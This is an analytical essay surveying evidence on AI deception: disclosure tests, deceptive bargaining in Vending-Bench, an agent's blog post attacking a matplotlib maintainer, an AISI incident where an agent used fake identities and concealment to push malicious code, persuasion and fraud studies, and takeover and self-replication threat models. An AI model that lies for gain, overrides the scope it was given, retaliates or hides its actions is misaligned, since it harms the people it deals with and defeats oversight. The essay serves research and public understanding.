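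In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the blogger thinkingaides wondered how a model that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA could pay anyone, and first found an analysis of the case by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, by the same blogger, uses the transcript to criticise sensational accounts of a lying, manipulative AI. The criticism is right about autonomy, since the testers chose the goal, the method and the means of payment, and one of them helped the model when it got stuck. It is less convincing about the lie, because nothing in the published transcript told the model to invent a disability. But this was one run, selected by the testers from a larger project, so it shows that a 2023 model could produce a useful lie when a stranger asked what it was, but not how often it would.

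### Does a model admit to being an AI when asked?

Researchers have since put the worker's question to other models more than a million times. For *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) first asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would write or say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions about whether the speaker was an AI. Others were questions about the speaker's life or suggestions of a video call, and more than a third didn't test the speaker's identity.

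The researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then asked 17 text models the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, but did not tell it whether to admit to being an AI. The table gives the estimated probability that each model admitted it.

| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, 92.3%; Claude Opus 4.6, 66.0%; Claude Sonnet 4, 51.5% |
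| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 85.6%; o4-mini, 28.3%; GPT-4o, 12.6% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, 55.2% |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small, 54.1%; Mistral Large, 7.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 41.3% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B, 31.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30.5%; Gemini 3 Flash, 22.7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 23.4%; V3, 14.7% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, 12.5% |

Across the whole evaluation, about 45% of responses admitted to being an AI, 35% claimed to be human and 20% avoided the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses and agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 305.

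The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Disclosure also varied with the role. Models admitted to being an AI in 72% of cases when they were collecting information and 40% when they were handling customer service, but only 17% when they were playing someone on a dating site, where a false answer would often do the most harm.

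An operator can suppress disclosure with one sentence. When the researchers told the three best text models and the three best speech models "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to below 5%, from nearly 90% with no role. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also found that adversarial instructions suppressed disclosure in an earlier test of six text models, but it used a small set of artificial questions.

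The false answers under that instruction clearly came from the operator. Those in the main test are harder to classify, because nobody had told the model to pose as a human. A bank's chat representative could be a bot, yet most models often answered as if the role required a person. They were probably filling in details of their assigned role, which is closer to confabulation than to lying for gain, since a model gains nothing by claiming to be human in a one-question test.

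Diep, who works at Google, examined cases in which the instructions do describe a human. He gave 16 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, one of four professional personas, such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. He then asked each model four questions, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. The models acknowledged being AIs in 36.2% of answers when they had a professional persona, compared with at least 99.8% when they had no persona or were described as an ordinary AI assistant. One model with the neurosurgeon persona described going through medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

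| Model, with a professional persona | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% |

The selection covers the range Diep found, and larger models weren't reliably more honest. He calls the invented careers "credential fabrication" and doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive. His follow-up experiment supports that caution. When he added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas the general instruction to "always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. The models seem to have treated the biography as part of the job until the operator specifically told them to be honest about their nature. The effect of that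 instruction on disclosure ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90.

DeepSeek's V3 came first in Diep's audit and close to the bottom in *RealityTest*. The two may have tested different versions of the model, and their methods also differed. Diep asked about expertise and counted indirect admissions, such as a mention of training data. A company can't assume that a model that did well in one test will be open with the company's customers.

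### Lies that pay, in a simulated shop

The models in those tests had no goal that a lie could serve. Andon Labs, which runs Luna's shop, gives agents such a goal in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent in the current version orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year, and the headline score is the average of five runs. In a second format, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete. The suppliers and customers are simulated, so the agents can't cheat real people.

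Claude Opus 4.6 turned its initial $500 into about $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as finding the model "highly motivated to win" and more prone to concerning actions than earlier models. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that the model won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, although it had also ordered from competitors. The model also cited rival prices for chips, but those prices appeared nowhere in the simulation's data. At the end of the year it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies.

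Andon Labs went on to test newer Claude models.

| Model | What Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Lies to suppliers and customers, and price-fixing |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Power-seeking and deceptive bargaining similar to Opus 4.6's |
| Opus 4.8 | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | An invented rival quote, and price-fixing |
| Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes, and 11 broken truces with competitors |

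These are the best examples of lies that help with a task. The false statements lowered costs, and the simulation keeps a complete record of which quotes existed. Some of the lies resemble human bargaining, where people often exaggerate how good their other offers are. The refund is more serious, because the customer relied on a promise about their own money. The agents that broke price-fixing truces went back on their word to competitors but may have helped customers.

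Opus 4.8 is the only model in the table for which the lab reported a clear improvement, but it also ran its business poorly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it accepted roughly twice the prices that Opus 4.7 negotiated and wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run, it lost over $9,000 on a "membership". Perhaps it bargained badly because it had stopped bluffing, and training that made it more honest also made it more trusting. But honesty doesn't explain why it also left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its goods, so it may just have been worse at the whole task. Comparing negotiations in which Opus 4.7 lied with those in which it didn't would show how much it gained by lying.

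Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deceptive tactics returned, and that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Opus 5 once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

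These reports describe striking episodes but mostly don't give rates. The difference between eleven broken truces and the GPT model's two or Kimi's one is real, but a model that proposes more truces also has more to break. Andon Labs chose which episodes to describe, as it did with Luna. The reports also don't establish whether the models treated the simulation as a game, in which bluffing may be an accepted move.

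### The blog post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and he reviews code that strangers offer to the project. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change that might have made the library faster. Willison (2026) describes the code as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh, who had not agreed to take part in any test, rejected it. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

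Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He believes the agent wrote and published it autonomously, and he sees the case as a sign that agents could carry out blackmail threats. Blackmail normally involves a threat made in advance, whereas this agent attacked him after he had refused. The post still pressured him, because he could expect similar treatment if he turned down other agents.

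The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to the blogger Jonas, said they hadn't ordered the attack and had only given the agent a "soul" and let it run. In OpenClaw, a "soul" is a file of standing instructions about the agent's personality. If the file told the agent to stand up for itself, for instance, then the operator helped cause the attack without asking for it, and the case would fall somewhere between following an instruction and overreach.

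The operator's statement needs the same caution as any other claim that an agent acted alone, and a person could even have written the post. It would help to have the full logs and to run the same set-up many times with the same rejection, using the original personality file in some runs and a neutral one in others.

Jonas argues that such an attack takes the operator almost no effort, while the post can stay online for future employers to find. A human would have needed days to research and write the same post. Even if very few agents respond to rejection this way, maintainers who reject many contributions from agents could face such attacks repeatedly.

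### Nineteen actions on the open internet

The most serious evidence so far comes from a safety test that reached real people. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must find protected data. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines.

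AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

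Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The 21% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start behaving like this in a fresh test.

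AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The fake identities served the agent's goal, so this fits our definition of deception. In a passage of the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain to what extent the model recognised that its targets were real. Believing that everyone in the exercise was simulated would be a different mistake from knowingly manipulating a stranger, though the maintainer would have faced the same pressure in either case.

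Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. The label fits the evidence well, because AISI had asked for a solution and hadn't ruled out manipulating people to get one. The deception is still real, since an agent can pursue a badly specified goal by lying.

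So far, outsiders have had to rely on AISI's interpretation of its own logs. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it plans to have METR review the incident independently.

### Did the tests invite the behaviour?

A sceptic could say that all these experiments were set up to produce deception. GPT-4 had a task that required getting past a barrier against software, and it had a false name to use. Diep told his models that they were human professionals. Vending-Bench scores an agent on profit, and Futurism notes that its suppliers may themselves be dishonest. AISI's conditions were especially provocative, because in a number of its runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models to overstep.

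This is a good reason not to apply the test rates elsewhere. An agent that books a table or renews a library book seldom has anything to gain by lying, so the 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is almost no guide to such errands. AISI also tested the models in configurations that aren't on sale, and it reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The objection is weaker as an explanation of why the models deceived anyone, because models in the same set-up behaved differently. The lab found no deception when Opus 4.8 ran the same simulated business as Opus 4.7, and five of the seven models AISI tested stayed within bounds in all 44 of their combined runs. In *RealityTest*, rates ranged from 7.8% to 92.3% across models given the same questions and roles. The set-up gives a model an opportunity or a motive to lie, but whether it does also depends on how its developer trained it.

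AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. If AISI published separate rates for runs with correct and faulty prompts, readers could see how much the faulty prompt contributed.

Some of the invitations are also ordinary. A shop owner will ask an agent to make a profit, suppliers do sometimes cheat, and the dissatisfied rail customer in the refund experiment told her agent to do everything it could. Few operators will think to tell an agent not to invent a rival quote. AISI didn't tell its agents not to manipulate people either, because such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The attack on Shambaugh happened outside any test, over a minor change to a charting library. Tests could also understate the problem, if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is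 being tested.

Newer OpenAI models and Google Pro models are more honest about being AIs. The rate at which they admitted it rose from 12.6% for GPT-4o to 85.6% for GPT-5.1, and from 12.8% to 30.5% among Google's Pro models. Lies that help with a task have not declined in the same way. They disappeared from Vending-Bench with Opus 4.8 but came back with Fable 5, and the model responsible for most of the actions in AISI's test was one of the newest available. The two kinds of honesty don't seem to go together. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI about two-thirds of the time when asked directly, but in the simulated shop it lied to its suppliers about where else it was buying.

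## How well does automated deception work on people?

The suppliers that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to were simulated, so that test can't show whether a real person would have believed it. Other researchers have tested models on people, but they usually told the model to pass as human or to change someone's mind. Their results therefore show how well models deceive people on instruction, not how often they do so unprompted.

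### Can people tell?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran it with recent language models and published the results first as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and then in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had up to five minutes, with both conversations side by side on the screen. An interrogator who can't tell the difference should pick the model as the person about half the time.

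Each model had one of two sets of instructions. The short version told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The long version added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 56%. Without it, the figures were 36% and 38%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

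A score of 73% means that interrogators did worse than chance. They probably noticed a difference between the two witnesses and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many judged by typos, tone or gut feeling, and a persona that writes casual slang does well on such checks. Most made small talk, which helped them little. Interrogators who typed nonsense or ordered the witness to ignore its instructions were right most often, though they may have been better at the task anyway.

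The researchers supplied the persona, after trying five prompts on seven models and keeping the one that worked best. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but are less able to work out how. An agent without a prompted persona might therefore be easier to spot, at least for someone who is looking. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but Dennis had no such warning about the messages from Ruth's agent.

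Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new people and a longer, fixed time of 15 minutes per game, but interrogators still often mistook models for people. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMA 3.1 in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the result doesn't rule out a moderate ability to tell the model from a person.

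Knowing the person being imitated may help people detect an imitation more than extra time does. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared a particular person's real answers with models' imitations of them. Five strangers chose some of the imitations more often than the real answers, while seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. Twelve judges are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense because an acquaintance can check an answer against what they remember about the person.

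In 2025, listeners could still usually tell when an AI system was speaking. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgments of short recorded conversations. Listeners took nine AI speech systems for human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems' speech made sense but lacked natural rhythm, emotion, hesitations and breathing sounds.

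Voices have probably improved since then, and a person who answers the phone isn't trying to spot a machine. An ABC Radio host in Brisbane needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had called her about property, was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

People can become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at detecting fake ones. Notebookcheck describes a study in which listeners correctly identified 64.1% of real voices, down from 72.7%, and 71.2% of fake ones, down from 72.9%.

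### The covert experiment on Reddit

Passing as human is of little use to a deceiver unless it changes what the other person thinks or does. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written comments could change the views of people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted the comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion group with almost four million members. Members post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives the share of the AI-written comments that earned a delta.

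| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models that saw the post and a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Models that saw only the post | 17% |
| A model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The personal details came from another model, which had read the poster's earlier messages, and they made almost no difference.

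The comparison with human members favours the models, because the system drafted 16 replies to each post and a model chose the best one, whereas the 3% figure for members is an average over their direct replies, including hasty ones. But the personalised comments still ranked above about 98% of experienced members who had earned many deltas.

The team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they had since disappeared from the site. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. The Decoder reports totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which presumably include the deleted posts and follow-up replies.

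Nobody in the group knew that a machine was writing the comments, and the team reported that no member had voiced a suspicion. The accounts also claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the accounts weren't acting autonomously, and people were responsible for the false claims. The identities make the results harder to interpret. Readers give a trauma counsellor credit for experience, so they may have awarded some deltas for a false biography rather than a good argument.

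When the experiment became public in April 2025, critics objected that the members hadn't consented. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said it was investigating and the results would stay unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Nobody had shown that the figures were wrong, but without publication they never went through peer review.

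### AI against debaters and canvassers

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used people who had agreed to take part. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

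| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random participants | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 models | About 12.9 |

The debaters chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

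The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number closely predicted persuasion.

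False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. Dishonesty would therefore have put a persuader at almost no disadvantage in these conversations.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model, or ask them to guess. Some participants must have suspected a model, because it could write 294 words in under a second, which no person can do. The slower version of the AI seemed more human to participants but persuaded them less, so the AI's advantage can't have depended on passing as human. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect. Telling people they are talking to an AI might protect them from a false friendship but still leave them open to its arguments.

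In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The canvassers had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text, so they may do better in person. People also give away part of an unexpected pound more easily than they give up their savings.

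When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters in politics, where the vote may come months after the conversation, but it matters less in fraud, where the victim only has to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

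### Romance fraud

Criminals already use models, mostly as tools for human workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends a target by text over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them forced by traffickers to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding and befriending targets.

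From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. Workers copied the text back and forth by hand. A few operations were testing ways for one worker to handle several targets at once, but no insider described a model running a whole fraud, or even the whole process of building trust. Trafficked workers still cost less than API access to a model, and the operations left the final request for money to senior staff.

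In this kind of fraud, people use AI for part of the work. It is much more common in the evidence than fraud that an agent runs by itself. Ramsey, in *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments*, relays a warning from Britain's National Trading Standards about cold callers who pretend to conduct a lifestyle survey and use a cloned voice to set up direct debits. As described, AI supplied the voice. A total for "AI-linked fraud" would include both this scheme and the compounds, although no agent ran either.

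Loss figures for scams in general show even less about agents. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, but the estimate doesn't separate operations that used AI from those that didn't.

To test whether a model could do the befriending alone, the researchers recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

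Volunteers trusted the agent more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, the agent and the human each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the agent asked, 46% of volunteers installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked.

The trust result is stronger than the app result. The app percentages correspond to ten people who complied with the agent and four who complied with the human. Because every volunteer had both partners, the test depends on the people who complied with only one of them. On an exact test, the difference is significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent (p = 0.03). If even one of them didn't, p rises to 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps, and the agent's productivity app may have been more appealing than the human's puzzle app regardless of who recommended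 it.

Unlike the scammers they stood in for, the human partners didn't have months of practice and weren't working under threat. Gressel and colleagues accept that real operators might do better. The volunteers also had to keep chatting, whereas many real targets drop out after the first message.

Some volunteers had doubts during the week. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects. But when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the agent had left plenty of clues, which people overlooked because they had no reason to check. A warning might therefore help more in a week-long chat than it did in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

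Automatic checks did worse. The researchers asked three models with the same instructions 300 direct questions about whether they were AI, and none admitted it. They also ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as misclassifying teasing as harassment. One of the filters had caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The early weeks of a romance fraud read like the start of a friendship, so a filter that judges messages one at a time has nothing suspicious to detect.

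### Phishing by email and phone

Phishing, in which someone sends a message or makes a call to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or pay, takes much less time than a false romance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Fully automated AI emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 25 people, so either the AI or the experts could actually be much better than the other.

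Clicking a link in a phishing email doesn't always lead to a loss. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test inside a large organisation that also counted how many people went on to enter data. The email's topic made far more difference than whether AI or a human wrote it. With one topic, 6.6% of people entered data after an AI-written email and 5.3% after a human-written one. With another, 0 of 216 people did so after an AI-written email and 1 of 228 after a human-written one.

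In the most recent study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults, who heard recordings of AI scam calls or read transcripts. According to a summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, whether or not people thought the caller was an AI. This agrees with the British persuasion study. Frequent users of AI were no better than others at recognising the AI voices, although the listeners most familiar with AI did best in Li and colleagues' game.

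These participants were responding to a recorded scenario in a survey, not a call at home, and their own money wasn't at risk. The study is good evidence that AI callers can match human ones under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how many people would pay in a real call. The same caution applies to its economic analysis, which suggests that voice phishing would already be profitable with several of the models.

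### How a low success rate can pay

The effect of cheaper conversations is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a fraudster pays *c* for each conversation and succeeds with a share *p* of the targets. The fraudster keeps *G* from each success after paying for everything that follows, including money laundering. The average profit per conversation is

p × G − c,

so the fraud breaks even when p = c/G. Every figure below is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and none is an estimate of real costs.

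| | Paid human worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation, *c* (assumed) | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| Kept from each success, *G* (assumed) | $500 | $500 |
| Success rate, *p* (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Income from 10,000 conversations | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 conversations | $50,000 | $500 |
| Profit or loss | Loss of $45,000 | Profit of $4,500 |
| Break-even success rate, *c/G* | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

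The agent doesn't have to persuade people as well as the worker does for this to hold. If it convinced only one person in 5,000, a fifth of the assumed rate, it would still make $500. A model can therefore be useful to a fraudster even if it does worse than skilled humans in experiments.

The compounds show that the first row can be wrong. When insiders described them, their workers cost less than a model. This is consistent with the finding that AI phone fraud could make a profit, since forced labour can make a larger one. Falling model prices could change that, and so could police raids, because agents don't need a building full of people.

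### Is conversation what limits fraud?

A sceptic could reply that other parts of fraud are harder than talking to victims. A fraudster also needs ways to reach people, accounts that platforms don't close, somewhere to receive the money, and a way to turn it into cash without getting caught. A language model supplies none of these. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that login and verification systems limit whom a persuasive AI can reach. A website's bot protection stopped Hannah Fry's agent Cass from buying paperclips, and a criminal's agent would meet the same barriers.

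The example supports much of this objection. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a false profile cost $70 to $100 to set up. If a $90 profile reaches 200 people before the platform removes it, it adds 45 cents to the cost of each conversation. The agent's total cost per conversation is then 50 cents, and its $4,500 profit disappears. Banks could also eliminate the profit, without any help from the platforms, by stopping nine out of ten payments. *G* would then fall to $50, and the original agent would take in $500 and spend $500. Once conversation is nearly free, the fraud's profitability depends on the other costs, over which platforms and banks have some control.

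Despite this objection, automating the conversations would make a difference. In the division that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on the conversations, which suggests that this work is hard to do without many people. If software replaced them, the number of victims the senior staff can handle at once would still be a limit. But the senior staff could earn more by choosing from a larger pool of people who already trust the person they think they are talking to.

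Automation could also change who becomes a victim. Scam operators currently drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts, because pursuing them isn't worth weeks of a worker's time. An agent that costs a few cents could keep writing to all of them.

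## Could an AI agent use hired people to do serious harm?

An AI agent with money can pay people to do things software can't, such as drive cars, sign for packages and walk into buildings. Ruth's agent paid Dennis to fetch a parcel. Another agent might arrange equally ordinary errands that together produce something dangerous, either because its operator wanted it to or because it had strayed from its instructions. So far the whole sequence appears only in arguments and invented scenarios, but there is evidence about its parts.

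### The argument from hired hands

The idea that an AI could act through people predates agents that can hire them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine with "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond those of people. Holden Karnofsky's summary of these in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* includes manipulating human psychology and quickly building wealth that the system or its human allies would control. Such a machine wouldn't need a body, because it could persuade or pay people to act for it.

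Karnofsky then drops the assumption of superior intelligence and supposes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies could rent servers and property. Because these would officially belong to humans, the authorities would find it hard to see the danger. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

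Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want this and asks only whether they could succeed. A more modest question is whether one agent with a bank card could get strangers to contribute to a fire or an attack, perhaps without their knowing. This would not require hundreds of millions of copies or allies who have chosen a side, but a single agent also lacks the numbers on which Karnofsky's argument depends.

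### Six things the agent would need

The agent would have to obtain money, pass identity checks, recruit workers, divide the job so that no worker sees the whole, keep the plan hidden, and recover when something goes wrong.

Some of the best evidence on these steps comes from tests for a different danger, that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. *RepliBench*, from the UK's AISI, describes 20 kinds of test, which cover getting the model's own files, obtaining money and computing power, installing copies, and keeping access to them. The tests ran in isolated systems, with simulated services where possible. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

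Those scores are now old, and METR's measurements suggest that agents have become much more capable since. The tests are also easier than the real world. AISI reasons that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but warns that one with a perfect score might still fail outside the laboratory, or never try.

Getting money was among the things the models did best. They handled cryptocurrency transactions and sometimes persuaded simulated people to pay them. Agents with real customers have done worse. Luna's shop lost money, and Hannah Fry's agent sold no mugs. But most agents spend their operator's money, so an operator who wants to cause harm can fund it even if the agent earns nothing.

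Identity checks were a much greater obstacle. Every model failed AISI's simulated version of the check that financial companies run on new customers, although AISI expected better image generators to raise the scores. It concluded that agents would struggle to use ordinary finance without human helpers. An agent that can hire people might find such helpers, and some bounties on RentAHuman were for accounts in bulk. An account obtained this way would lead back to a real person, whom the police could question.

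Recruitment has the most evidence behind it, because Luna filled its jobs and the lobster agent found a man to do its job. But those jobs were lawful and mostly pleasant, so they don't show how people would respond if an agent offered them illegal or unpleasant work.

It is easy to plan how to divide harmful work among hired people, but harder to make the pieces fit together. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that splits the preparation for a terrorist attack into five errands, each of them legal. Workers who don't know what their errand is for can't tell when it has gone wrong. The agent sees only what they send back, and sometimes not even that, since the lobster agent couldn't look at the photographs of its own job.

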